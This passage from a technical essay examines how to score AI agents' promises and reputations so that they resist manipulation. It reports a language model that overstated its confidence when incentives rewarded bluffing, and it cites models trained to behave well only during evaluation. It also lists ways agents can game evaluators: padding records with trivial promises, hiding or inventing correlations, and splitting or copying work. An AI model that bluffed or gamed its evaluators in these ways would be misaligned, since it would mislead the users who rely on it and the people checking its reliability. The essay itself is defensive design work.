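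In the two-round version, honest reporting is never an equilibrium if the report affects the agent's earnings. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so bluffing would not harm the agent. An agent that cares enough about the current fee always claims high confidence. Understating confidence on an easy task can also benefit the agent, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest. These results assume that the user updates her beliefs perfectly and considers only the current round when deciding.

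The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the current fee, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, less often than the theory predicted. In cases where the theory predicted that an agent would always claim high confidence, the model did so on only 72% of hard tasks, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would trust it.

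The model also answered multiple-choice maths questions without being told its chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. The game's incentives doubled this gap, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The model's reports also became less informative, because the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. When the model stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% in it.

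The researchers calculate that, because of the bluffing in the first experiment, a user who takes reports literally would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss is due to information missing from the reports, so even a user who knows exactly how the agent bluffs can't recover that part. These figures come from a model that had a clear reason to bluff and faced no penalty for inaccuracy. A proper score would add such a penalty, but Lovén and Tarkoma's result implies that it wouldn't make every report honest.

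### The price of a broken near-certainty

The log score penalizes confident failures heavily. An agent that breaks a promise stated at 99.9% loses about 10 bits, as much as it would lose on ten promises stated at 50%. If it keeps the promise, it loses only 0.0014 bits. If it claims certainty and fails, its log loss is infinite. Under the Brier score, the loss for breaking the 99.9% promise is 0.998, about four times the loss on a promise stated at 50%.

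The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely unlikely that then happens. McCutcheon accepts this consequence. Someone who considers an event impossible should be willing to bet any amount against it, so an unlimited penalty seems fair. He adds that the penalty is only about 40 bits for someone who gave the event a one-in-a-trillion chance.

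That defence is less convincing when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly records one kept promise in a thousand as broken. An agent that keeps 99.99% of its promises and states that probability will lose 13.3 bits each time this happens. Under any proper score, the agent does best by stating the chance that the evaluator will record the promise as kept, which is about 99.9%.

If an evaluator caps the loss, say at 5 bits, the score is no longer proper. An agent with a 99% chance of success would expect to lose 0.064 bits by stating that probability, but only 0.05 by claiming certainty. With this cap, any agent above about 92% minimizes its expected loss by claiming certainty, so the evaluator can't distinguish a 93% promise from a 99.9% one.

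The cap also breaks additivity. If an agent states a 25% probability for each of three steps and completes them all, it loses 2 bits per step, or 6 in total. If it instead makes a single promise for the whole project, stated at 1/64, the cap reduces the loss from 6 bits to 5.

Limiting the allowed statements to between 1% and 99% is better. The largest possible loss is then 6.64 bits, and an agent whose true probability is in that range still does best by stating it. But additivity fails here too. An agent can state 5% for one step and 10% for the next, but for the 0.5% chance of completing both, the closest it can state is 1%. If it completes both, it loses 7.64 bits on two separate promises and 6.64 on a single one. No strictly proper score can be strongly additive and also limit losses, because by Smith and Bickel's theorem only the log score is strongly additive, and its losses have no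 upper limit.

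## Scoring a set of promises jointly

The most direct way to avoid excess credit is to score each promise by its conditional chance of being kept, as with the steps of the software migration.

### Conditional credit

The evaluator can do this in four steps:

1. List the promises in an order chosen before anyone knows the results, such as the order of their deadlines.
2. Estimate the benchmark chance of the first promise as usual.
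3. For each later promise, estimate how often a typical agent would keep it, given how the promises above it on the list turned out.
4. Give log₂(1/b) bits for each kept promise, where b is this conditional chance, and subtract the matching charge for each broken one.

The ten promises that all depend on the repair of one server show the effect of joint scoring. The first has a 10% chance of being kept and earns 3.32 bits. Once the agent has kept it, the server works and the other nine are certain to be kept, so they earn nothing. The total is 3.32 bits, compared with 33.2 if each promise were scored separately.

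The later promises may not be quite certain, because a customer's own equipment could still fail. If each has a 95% chance of being kept given that the agent kept all the earlier ones, each adds 0.07 bits and the total is 3.99 bits.

When the agent keeps every promise, the total doesn't depend on the order, because

P(A) · P(B given A) = P(B) · P(A given B) = P(A and B)

The conditional credits always add up to log₂[1/P(all kept)], so there is no excess credit.

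The order matters when the agent breaks some of the promises. Suppose two customers, Ann and Bob, use the server, and the agent has a 10% chance of keeping its promise to each, or 95% if it keeps the other promise. It keeps its promise to Ann and breaks its promise to Bob. If the evaluator scores Ann's promise first, the agent gains 3.32 bits. Bob's promise then has a 95% chance, and breaking it loses the agent 1.41 bits, for a total of 1.92. If the evaluator scores Bob's promise first, the agent loses 0.37 bits. Ann's promise then has a chance of about 1 in 180, and keeping it gains the agent 7.49 bits, for a total of 7.12. A typical agent's expected score is zero in either order, but an agent that could choose the order after learning which promises it kept would gain.

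An evaluator can avoid this by comparing how likely the whole record is for a reliable agent and for an unreliable one:

log₂[P(record, if reliable) / P(record, if unreliable)]

This gives the same total regardless of the order in which the promises are scored, even for records with failures. But the evaluator needs two sets of conditional probabilities instead of one.

### Dividing credit between promises

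Even when the total is fixed, each promise's share depends on the order in which they are scored. This doesn't matter if one agent made all the promises and has a single score, but it does if several agents made them. Suppose three developers on a team each make one of the three earlier promises about a web page's loading time (with chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1), and the page loads fast enough that all three are kept. The table gives each promise's credit in bits.

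| Order of scoring | Three seconds | Two seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Two seconds, then three, then one | 0 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| Hardest first | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.11 | 0.61 | 2.61 |

Economists call the average over all orders the Shapley value. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) uses it to divide a buyer's payment among people who sell data for training prediction models. The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: it pays out the whole amount, treats interchangeable contributions equally, gives nothing to a contribution that never adds anything, and adds up across tasks. Calculating it exactly requires considering every subset of contributions, but averaging over a random sample of orders gives a good approximation.

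A simpler rule would credit each promise with the amount the total would fall if that promise were removed. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, for identical datasets, this rule gives every copy zero. For the ten promises about one server, nobody would get credit for the repair.

The Shapley value can also be gamed with copies. If two sellers offer the same data, each gets half the payment. If one of them lists a second copy, that seller gets two thirds. Similarly, if two engineers repair the server together and each promises the repair to one customer, each would get 1.66 bits. If one of them makes the same promise to nine more customers, she gets 3.02 bits and her colleague gets 0.30. The total stays at 3.32 bits, but her extra promises shift credit from her colleague to her.

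Agarwal and colleagues reduce each share according to how similar the item is to all the others, multiplying it by

exp(−λ × sum of similarities)

where an exact copy has a similarity of 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, each of the two sellers starts with 18% of the payment. Listing a copy lowers the copier's total to 9%, so copying doesn't pay. But it also cuts the innocent seller's share to 4.5%, and 63% of the payment went undistributed even before anyone copied.

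Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the owner of each item is unknown, no rule can both distribute the full payment and prevent gains from copying. For example, a rule that treats three identical items equally and pays out everything must give each a third, so whoever owns two gets two thirds. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes other rules that resist copying, including a reduced version of the Shapley value that never pays out more than the total.

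If the evaluator knows which agent made each promise, an easier solution is to combine each engineer's promises into one and then divide the credit between the engineers. Each engineer again gets 1.66 bits. This works unless an agent operates under several names.

### Paying for improvements to a forecast

Another approach is to keep one public forecast and reward people for improving it. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), works this way. Anyone may replace the current forecast, and they then receive the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. This is the same as scoring against a benchmark set by the previous forecast.

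Suppose the forecast for the server repair starts at 10% and three people report in turn.

| Report | Bits if repaired | Bits if not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| First person raises 10% to 60% | +2.58 | −1.17 |
| Second person raises 60% to 90% | +0.58 | −2.00 |
| Third person repeats 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +3.17 | −3.17 |

The total depends only on the initial and final forecasts, no matter how many people take part. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the mechanism "avoids paying for the same information twice".

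The market has to cover correlated promises in one joint forecast to stop an agent from earning credit for them repeatedly. If the evaluator ran a separate forecast for each of the ten customers, one person could raise every forecast from 10% to 90% and collect 31.7 bits in total after a single repair.

A joint market also costs its sponsor less. The sponsor of a log market should expect to pay at most the entropy of the initial forecast. For ten promises that all depend on the server, this is 0.47 bits, compared with 4.69 for ten separate markets. Hanson also shows that with three or more outcomes, the log rule is the only one under which a bet on event A given event B leaves the forecast for B unchanged. Someone who knows that two promises depend on each other can therefore bet on the link without betting on whether either will succeed. This gives outsiders a reason to expose common causes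 that the agent has hidden.

However, a market scoring rule rewards information about the repair, so the person who does the work may earn nothing. If a well-informed customer has already raised the forecast to 90%, the engineer can gain at most 0.15 bits by promising the repair and completing it. An evaluator who wants to measure reliability would have to record the forecast just before each promise and stop other people from claiming the credit first.

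### Limiting influence

Evaluators can also limit how much anyone relies on an agent until it has proved useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarizes the influence limiter, an algorithm that Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 for websites that recommend items such as films or articles. People with a stake in these recommendations can distort them with dishonest ratings, often from many fake accounts.

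The algorithm tracks how much each person's ratings improve or worsen its predictions for a given user. When someone else rates an item, the algorithm changes its prediction of the user's rating. If the user later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether the change made the prediction more accurate. It limits each rater's influence so that the harm from their next rating can't exceed the good from all their earlier ratings plus a small starting allowance, c/n. An attacker with up to n accounts can therefore do at most c of harm in total.

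Suppose an evaluator forecasts whether each promised job will succeed and scores the forecasts with the Brier score. Let c be 1, the Brier loss from one completely wrong forecast, and let n be 100, so a new agent has an allowance of 0.01. The agent promises a job that the evaluator thinks has a 50% chance of success. The evaluator may raise the forecast only to 51%, because the increase adds 0.01 to the evaluator's loss if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds, the better forecast roughly doubles the allowance. After keeping eight such promises in a row, the agent has enough influence to move a 50% forecast to 100%.

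Padding a set with near-certain promises earns almost nothing under this scheme. If the evaluator already expects success with 99% probability, a kept promise can reduce the Brier loss by at most 0.0001.

To handle correlated promises, the evaluator should also divide the agent's allowance among all promises pending at once. Keeping ten promises about the same server then increases the allowance by about as much as keeping one promise backed by the full allowance. The evaluator doesn't need to know that the promises are related, but an agent that completes ten unrelated jobs at the same time also gains only that much.

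The guarantee covers only the immediate harm to each prediction. A rating can also mislead the system about later ratings, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open. The algorithm also discards useful information from honest newcomers, in an amount that grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami prove that every system with the same guarantee must lose about as much in the worst case. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no useful system of this kind is possible. When applied to promise scores, the limiter counts prediction errors, so an agent could earn influence on low-value jobs and use it on a high-value one unless the evaluator weights errors by value.

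The algorithm also needs repeated feedback on the same source. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol for large communities in which two people rarely meet more than once. Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user adds a total loss that grows no faster than k^(2/3). Some loss is inevitable because honest users have to interact with a dishonest one to learn that it is dishonest. The protocol decides which pairs of users should interact instead of giving each user a public score, and it assumes everyone has a verifiable identity.

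### Cheaper approximations

Estimating a conditional chance for every promise is a lot of work. An evaluator could instead group promises by their common cause and score each group once. The ten server promises would form one group, worth 3.32 bits if the agent keeps them all. If the evaluator doesn't know the chance of keeping a whole group, it can use the credit for the hardest promise in it. That credit is never too high when the agent keeps the whole group, because keeping all the promises can't be more likely than keeping the hardest one.

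Grouping promises by shared cause works well when the causes are separate, but causes often overlap. One promise may share a supplier with a second, which shares a cloud host with a third. Putting all three in one group discards some evidence, while separating them allows double counting. If the evaluator mistakenly splits the server promises into two groups of five, the agent gets 6.64 bits instead of 3.32.

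Alternatively, the evaluator can add up the credits and scale the total down to match the effective number of promises. For two promises with a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator divides by 1.3. If each promise has an even chance of being kept, keeping both earns 1.54 bits, close to the correct 1.62. If each has a 10% chance, keeping both earns 5.11 bits, above the correct 4.76. This discount is simple to apply, but it can give hard promises too much credit.

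*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a smoother method than grouping to stop near-identical tasks from dominating a benchmark, a collection of tests for AI models. The method places each task at a point in a space where similar tasks are close together, then draws a ball of a fixed radius around each point. Every location inside at least one ball has the same weight, which is split equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's final weight is its share of the total.

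Suppose three promises lie on a line and each ball has a radius of 1. The table shows how the weights change as two of the promises move apart while the third stays far away.

| Distance between the two close promises | Weight of each | Weight of the distant promise |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 or more | 33% | 33% |

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that every task keeps some weight, that near-copies get nearly equal weights, and that adding a near-copy barely changes the weight of any task more than two radii away. A small change in a promise therefore can't suddenly double its credit, as it might if the evaluator had to sort promises into groups. Exact weights are impractical to compute for large sets, but random sampling gives good estimates.

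Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the evaluator to choose the distances. The distance between two promises should reflect whether they succeed or fail together, which may have little to do with their wording. Promises to deliver the same report every Friday, for example, sound alike but may depend on different events each week.

### Models of the dependence

A complete description of n promises gives a probability for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of kept and broken promises. Ten promises have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) put the practical limit for storing every combination on computers of the time at about thirty yes-or-no events. Faster computers help little, because each additional promise doubles the number of combinations.

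A model of the common causes needs far fewer numbers. For the server, the evaluator can estimate the chance that the repair succeeds, then the chance that each promise is kept if it succeeds and if it fails. For ten promises this takes 21 numbers instead of 1,023 (the last of the 1,024 follows from the others). A network of such relationships is called a Bayes net. Hanson warns that even these models can require approximations, and that traders who find consistent errors in the approximate prices could turn a market's sponsor into a "money pump". An agent could likewise design sets of promises to exploit errors in an evaluator's model.

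Knowing the average correlation isn't enough to choose a model. Suppose each of ten promises has a 10% chance of being kept and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. In one model, a single event decides all ten promises 30% of the time, and otherwise they are independent. In the other, the chance of success varies gradually with working conditions from one project to the next. The calculation for this second model uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain probability. The table gives the chance of keeping each promise when the agent has kept all the earlier ones.

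| | One event sometimes decides all | Conditions vary gradually |
|---|---|---|
| First promise | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 37% | 37% |
| Third | 83% | 52% |
| Fourth | 98% | 61% |
| Tenth | Almost 100% | 81% |
| Credit for keeping all ten | 5.06 bits | 8.91 bits |

The models agree on every pair of promises but differ by almost 4 bits on the whole set. To choose between them, the evaluator would need records of how often typical agents keep three or more related promises together.

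Errors in the correlation matter more. In the gradual model, an agent that keeps all ten promises earns the following.

| Correlation the evaluator assumes | Credit for keeping all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2 bits |
| 0.1 | 15.9 bits |
| 0.3 | 8.9 bits |
| 0.7 | 4.7 bits |
| 1 | 3.3 bits |

If the true correlation is 0.3, assuming independence gives the agent 24.3 bits too many, while assuming perfect correlation gives it 5.6 bits too few. Assuming independence underestimates the correlation, and the same mistake was behind the overrated mortgage claims.

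An agent can also exploit an evaluator who assumes a high correlation to be safe. Suppose the promises to Ann and Bob are unrelated, but the evaluator believes that each has a 95% chance of being kept if the agent keeps the other. A typical agent usually breaks the first promise. The evaluator then considers the second almost impossible to keep, although its true chance is still 10%, and awards 7.49 bits if the agent keeps it. On average, a typical agent gains 0.51 bits from each such pair. Depending on what the evaluator assumes, an agent can therefore benefit from inventing false common causes as well as from hiding real ones.

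### When the agent knows more than the evaluator

The agent usually knows better than the evaluator what its promises depend on. Conditional credit, grouping and the effective-number discount all give the agent 33.2 bits for one repair if it hides that the promises depend on the server. Similarity weights do the same if the agent words the promises differently enough.

Hidden dependence matters mainly for hard promises. If an agent makes ten promises, each with a 99% chance of being kept, the chance of keeping them all is between 90% and 99%, whatever they depend on. Hidden dependence can therefore add at most 0.13 bits of excess credit, compared with 29.9 bits for ten promises with a 10% chance each. An evaluator with limited time should look for common causes among the hardest promises first.

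The evaluator could ask the agent for just one more number, its chance of keeping all ten promises. A proper score gives the agent a reason to answer honestly, as long as the answer doesn't also determine the difficulty weight. Suppose it does, and the evaluator awards log₂(1/p) bits for keeping the whole set, where p is the agent's answer, and also subtracts the answer's log loss. If the agent keeps every promise, the award and the loss cancel. If it breaks any, it loses log₂[1/(1 − p)], which is smallest when p is near zero. The agent would therefore always claim that complete success was almost impossible.

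Scoring the answer against a separate benchmark removes this incentive, but the evaluator may not know the right benchmark. If the evaluator multiplies the ten separate chances, the benchmark is one in 10 billion. An agent that honestly states a joint chance of 10% then expects to gain 2.85 bits, even if it is no better than typical at repairing servers. If the agent forecasts all 1,024 combinations, it expects to gain 4.22 bits, the total correlation calculated earlier. The evaluator might reasonably give this reward once to learn about the server, but an agent could then keep making promises with hidden common causes and collect a reward each time it revealed one.

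The evaluator can instead use a rule that requires no information about how the promises depend on each other. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) studies how to combine evidence against a hypothesis when each piece of evidence is the result of a bet. For promises, the hypothesis is that the agent is typical. A bet of 1 on a promise with benchmark chance b pays 1/b if the agent keeps the promise and nothing otherwise, so its average payout for a typical agent is 1. If the promises are independent, the evaluator can multiply the payouts, which is the same as adding log credits for promises that the agent keeps. If the dependence is unknown, the evaluator should average the payouts.

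If an agent keeps ten promises that each had a 10% chance, each bet returns 10, so the average is 10, which is worth 3.32 bits. A typical agent has at most a 10% chance of averaging 10 or more, however its promises depend on one another. Vovk and Wang prove that no rule that treats the bets alike and stays valid under every kind of dependence can exceed the average, unless its result is too low to count as evidence.

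With this safe score, an agent that completes ten unrelated jobs also gets only 3.32 bits, although it deserves 33.2. An evaluator who knows nothing about how the promises depend on one another can't give that agent its full score without also giving too high a score to the one that repaired a single server.

Scoring promises in batches recovers some of the lost credit. The evaluator can average the payouts within each quarter and multiply the averages across quarters, because Vovk and Wang also allow multiplication when each bet is fair given the earlier results. Keeping ten 10% promises in each of four quarters would earn 13.3 bits. The benchmarks for each new quarter have to reflect what happened before. If the server is already working, for example, another promise that it will work should earn almost nothing.

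A quarter with no kept promises would reduce the whole product to zero, so the evaluator should bet only part of the accumulated credit each time. If it bets half, the agent loses one bit in the worst possible quarter and gains 2.46 bits instead of 3.32 in a perfect quarter of 10% promises.

Averaging also changes what the agent gains from disclosure. If the evaluator assumes independence, the agent benefits by saying nothing about the server. If the evaluator averages by default, the agent can earn more only by showing that some promises have separate causes and belong in different groups. The agent may lie, but it has to make specific claims, such as that two customers use different servers. If one server failure then breaks both promises, the evaluator knows the claim was false and can merge the groups.

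## Choosing which promises count and what they put at risk

Joint scoring corrects the credit for a set of promises, but the agent still chooses which promises are in the set. An evaluator can limit that choice or make the agent risk something it wants to keep.

### Letting someone else write the list

An evaluator can set an exam by writing a list of jobs in advance, giving every agent the same list and scoring each job once. The agent then can't split a job, add easy ones or choose its own pass mark. The evaluator can also estimate benchmark chances more easily, because it can see how other agents did on the same jobs.

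A fixed list of promises doesn't prevent correlation. Forecasters in a contest all answer the same questions, but they can still make many of their answers depend on one election. Similarly, an agent could do all its assigned jobs with one untested tool. It could also practise the listed jobs and neglect everything else. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites language models that behaved well during evaluation and stopped doing so when their input suggested real use, though researchers had deliberately trained them to do this.

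To avoid a known list, the evaluator can wait until the agent has committed to its ordinary jobs, then score a random sample of them. Estimating 20 benchmark chances is much easier than estimating 200. But a sample of the agent's own promises has the same faults as the full record. If 40 of an agent's 50 promises are trivial, about 16 in a sample of 20 will be trivial too, and the padded agent's expected score is still 92%.

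Sampling by value works better. Auditors often pick dollars at random instead of invoices, which makes large invoices more likely to be chosen. If the ten original jobs were worth $1,000 each and the forty trivial ones a cent each, a random draw would land on a trivial job about once in 25,000 times. Splitting a $1,000 job into ten $100 jobs doesn't change the chance of drawing that work.

A small sample also reduces double counting. Suppose 10 of an agent's 200 promises depend on one server, so together they should earn the credit of one promise, and the agent keeps them all. If the evaluator scores every promise separately, 90% of the credit for those ten is excess. A random sample of 20 promises contains one of the ten on average, and two or more 26% of the time, so about a third of the credit they earn is excess. The agent can defeat this by making half its promises depend on the server.

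Agents can also choose which requests to accept. Suppose customers bring an agent 50 easy jobs, which it completes 99% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it completes 30% of the time. It keeps 64.5% of its promises if it accepts every job and 99% if it declines the hard ones. Dividing kept promises by requests rather than by promises made would favour accepting every job, which would score 64.5% against 49.5% for declining the hard ones. But that counts a refusal as a broken promise, although an honest refusal gives the customer time to hire someone else. Publishing the acceptance rate beside the score would show how selective an agent is without penalising refusals.

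### Credit in proportion to value

An evaluator can give credit in proportion to what the promisee received instead of counting promises. Suppose a marketplace shares a $60 bonus between two agents, one that delivered $100 of work and one that delivered $200. If the shares are proportional to the work delivered, the second agent gets $40 whether it works under one account or divides its work equally between two.

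| Rule for sharing the bonus | Second agent, one account | Second agent, two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $30 | $40 |
| In proportion to value | $40 | $40 |
| In proportion to value squared | $48 | $40 |

Equal shares reward splitting, and squared values reward merging. Economists call this kind of division a claims problem. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai proved general results in 2007 about rules that resist such manipulation. In the simple case, only proportional division works if the rule meets four conditions: it pays out the whole sum, gives nobody a negative amount, considers only the size of claims, and gives any group the same total whether its members claim separately or together. The proof has four steps:

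1. Choose one agent with claim c and merge all the others into a single claimant. Their total stays the same, so the chosen agent's award does too. The award therefore depends only on c, the sum of all claims C and the amount to be shared E. Call it f(c).
2. Merging agents with claims c and d must leave their total unchanged, so f(c + d) = f(c) + f(d).
3. This is the equation that led to the logarithmic weight. Since no award is negative, a larger claim never earns less, which leaves only f(c) = k·c.
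4. An agent that holds all the claims receives everything, so k = E/C and f(c) = E·c/C.

For promises, this means that credit has to be proportional to some quantity whose total stays the same when the agent divides its work. The result doesn't determine which quantity to use, and both dollars and the bits in a log weight qualify. It also doesn't cover failure, because each claim is a fixed amount, whereas a promise may deliver nothing.

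The software migration shows how to handle partial success. Suppose the company would pay $10,000 for a clean copy of its data and $100,000 for a complete migration. If the staff have switched but the old system is still running, the result is worth only $5,000, because the company has to pay for both systems. A typical agent then delivers an average of

0.4 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $15,500

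however it words its promises. The firm that copies data well and then stops earns an average of $9,500 per project if the copy is useful, and nothing if it isn't. For this to work, the evaluator must value what the company has when the work stops. If it adds up a price for each kept promise, it will miss that the second step made the company worse off.

Scoring promises by measured value also gives little credit to a trivial promise, or to a software release that passes nine clauses but fails the one the customer needs. Correlated promises are harder to judge. If ten customers benefit from one server repair, adding up their benefits correctly measures the good done but overstates the evidence that the agent is reliable.

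### Trust units committed to a sale

An agent can still use a good record to cheat on one large job. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of influencing a score rise with the amount of money that depends on that score. On Base, one of the networks in their survey of ERC-8004, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the median cost of raising an agent's score above 90.

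Trunits, the system by Kerr and Cohen that scales trust to the value of a sale, makes sellers risk the trust they have earned. Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, gives the procedure:

1. A seller who accepts an order worth V hands V/r trust units to the market operator, where r is a ratio the operator has chosen.
2. The operator holds the units until the buyer reports on the sale.
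3. If the buyer is satisfied, the operator returns the units plus a premium, p, for each unit.
4. If the buyer is dissatisfied, the seller loses the units.

With r = 5 and p = 0.2, a seller with 20 units can have up to $100 of sales pending. A $50 sale uses 10 of those units. The seller ends with 22 units if the buyer is satisfied and 10 if not.

Splitting a sale makes no difference, because two $5 sales together need 2 units and return 2.4, the same as one $10 sale. Padding is slow, because each dollar of honest sales lets the seller take on only 20 cents more in pending sales. To grow from $5 of pending sales to $1,000, a seller has to deliver $4,975 worth of goods over at least 30 rounds.

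Kerr argues that a seller who plans to cheat should always wait. If the goods cost a fraction c of the price V, cheating now brings in V. Delivering now and cheating on the next sale brings in (1 − c)·V + V, which is more. The same choice recurs at each sale, so the seller keeps delivering. This assumes another buyer will come. If the chance of that is s, waiting pays only if s is greater than c, so a seller whose goods cost 60% of the price needs more than a 60% chance of another sale. A seller who is about to leave the market has no reason to wait. Kerr's remedy is to let sellers sell their spare units, so that leaving honestly can pay better than cheating.

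A cash deposit could also discourage cheating, but Kerr shows that it has to be large. A seller who takes $100 for an item that costs $60 earns $40 by delivering it, but $50 by keeping the money and losing a $50 deposit. Unlike a deposit, trust units don't use up the seller's capital, and they cost the operator nothing to issue.

Trunits works poorly for difficult promises. An agent that keeps a promise with chance q gets back an average of q·(1 + p) units for each one it commits, so its balance shrinks on average if q is below 1/(1 + p), which is 83% when p = 0.2. A typical agent that promises the migration would lose an average of 88% of the units it commits.

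An evaluator could fix this by setting the premium at 1/b − 1, the same as fair betting odds. If an agent commits its whole balance to the migration and completes it, the balance grows tenfold. If the agent instead commits its whole balance to each step in turn, the balance is multiplied by 1.25, then 2, then 4, which is also a tenfold increase. Failing any step leaves it with nothing, as failing the single promise would. Splitting therefore doesn't change the final balance, provided the evaluator makes the agent carry its whole balance forward to each step.

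Committed units also limit double counting. If an agent backs each of ten promises about one server with a tenth of its balance and keeps them all, its balance grows tenfold, the same as if it had backed one promise with its whole balance. But as with averaged bets, the agent also gains no more from completing ten unrelated jobs at once than from completing one.

### Limits based on past trade

Post, Shah and Mislove, in *Bazaar*, set a separate limit for each pair of traders. Their system works in five steps:

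1. After each successful sale, the marketplace draws a link between the buyer and seller, or strengthens an existing one, by the sale's value.
2. Before a new sale, it calculates the maximum flow between the two, the largest amount that could pass through the network without exceeding the strength of any link.
3. If the flow is less than the price, it flags the sale as possibly fraudulent.
4. Otherwise, it chooses enough paths to cover the price and puts that amount of credit on hold.
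5. After positive feedback, it restores the credit and adds a direct link worth the price. After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, it only restores the credit. After negative feedback, it removes the credit permanently.

For example, suppose a buyer wants a $10 item from a seller they have never dealt with, but both have traded with the same two people. The system might put $2 on hold along the path through one of those people and $8 along the path through the other.

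Invented sales between fake accounts don't raise the limit. If a cheat's accounts have hundreds of dollars of fictitious trade among themselves but only a $5 link to anyone honest, together they can cheat honest buyers of at most $5. In general, a group can defraud outsiders only up to the value of its successful trade with them. Holding credit while sales are pending prevents the group from using the same links for many frauds at once.

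Post and colleagues tested the system on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million sales in five categories. They built each network from 80% of the feedback and tested it on the rest. The share of good sales wrongly flagged ranged from 1.11% for clothes to 4.68% for electronics. However, they left out users with fewer than five trades, who have the fewest links and would be flagged most often.

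They also estimated that the system would have flagged £164,792 worth of sales that later received negative feedback, or 36% of the total. For this estimate, they compared each seller's good and bad sales over the whole period instead of replaying them in order. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback may have been disappointed rather than cheated.

*AgentValve* adapts the idea to payments between AI agents. A program on a blockchain transfers each payment and reserves the credit behind it in one step, so two buyers can't rely on the same credit at once. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount honest buyers could lose stayed at its limit. Under two simpler scores, based on the number or value of positive reports, the potential loss grew in proportion to the number of identities.

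The protection blocked many ordinary payments. On a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of the test payments could not be supported by any combination of paths, and even the most permissive settings tested allowed only half. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, those settings allowed nearly all payments. Approving a simple payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is more than the one-cent payments common among AI agents.

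The limit applies only to losses at any one moment, so a cheat can build new credit through honest sales and then cheat again. The system also restores the credit behind a fraud if the buyer fails to report it before the deadline.

Neither system adjusts for difficulty. An agent loses the same credit for failing at an ambitious job as for failing at a routine one of the same price. Both systems are therefore better at limiting customers' losses than at measuring agents' ability.

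### Caps, separate records and cautious estimates

Evaluators can add simpler limits to almost any score, such as a cap on how much credit an agent can earn from one promisee or in one period. Xiong and colleagues found a reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They recommend capping each reviewer's influence and applying the cap to groups of accounts that received their first money from the same source.

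A cap per promisee doesn't help with the ten server promises, because each was made to a different customer. A cap of 10 bits per quarter would reduce their credit from 33.2 bits to 10, but it would do the same to an agent that completed ten hard, unrelated jobs. It would also encourage agents to spread related promises over several quarters.

Xiong and colleagues also suggest using a median, because one extreme rating can distort an average. On the networks they studied, a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. But medians are of little use for promises that are simply kept or broken, because an agent that keeps 60% of its promises has the same median as one that keeps them all.

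Separate records for different kinds and sizes of work stop an agent from using easy jobs in one category to hide failures in another. But they also make each record shorter. If an agent has made 50 promises and the evaluator divides them into five kinds of work and three sizes, the average record contains only about three.

An evaluator can allow for short records by reporting a cautious lower bound on the agent's chance of keeping a promise, instead of the fraction it has kept. One common choice is the lowest chance that would still produce a record at least this good 5% of the time. For an agent that has kept all n promises, this bound is 0.05 to the power 1/n.

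| Record | Fraction kept | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 94% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 83% |

Lower bounds make padding more rewarding if the record mixes easy and hard promises. The last two rows show an agent that kept six of ten promises and then added forty trivial ones. Padding raises the fraction of promises kept by 32 percentage points but the lower bound by 53, because the record looks both better and longer. The evaluator should therefore separate the easy promises first.

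Correlation also makes lower bounds too high. Fifty promises with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, so a perfect record supports a lower bound of roughly 39% instead of 94%.

### Judging over several periods

When many outcomes share a cause, one lucky bet can decide the results for a whole period. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. They stress that both the forecasts and the outcomes must come from different times, because otherwise one election could affect more than one period.

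The same approach helps with promises, though slowly. In the earlier ranking example, 90 agents keep 70% of their promises, and ten gamblers each make all of a quarter's promises depend on a single event with an even chance of happening. After one quarter, the top-ranked agent is almost always a gambler. If every quarter brings new events and the evaluator ranks agents by their average, a gambler comes first about 48% of the time after four quarters and 30% after eight.

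Showing each quarter's result beside the average would help more. A gambler's results swing between 0% and 100%, while an agent's results usually stay within about 10 percentage points of its average if it makes 20 independent promises a quarter. Quarterly results wouldn't expose a gambler who has won every time so far. They also don't help if the same cause affects several quarters, as when an agent depends on one supplier for two years.

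### When an agent can start again

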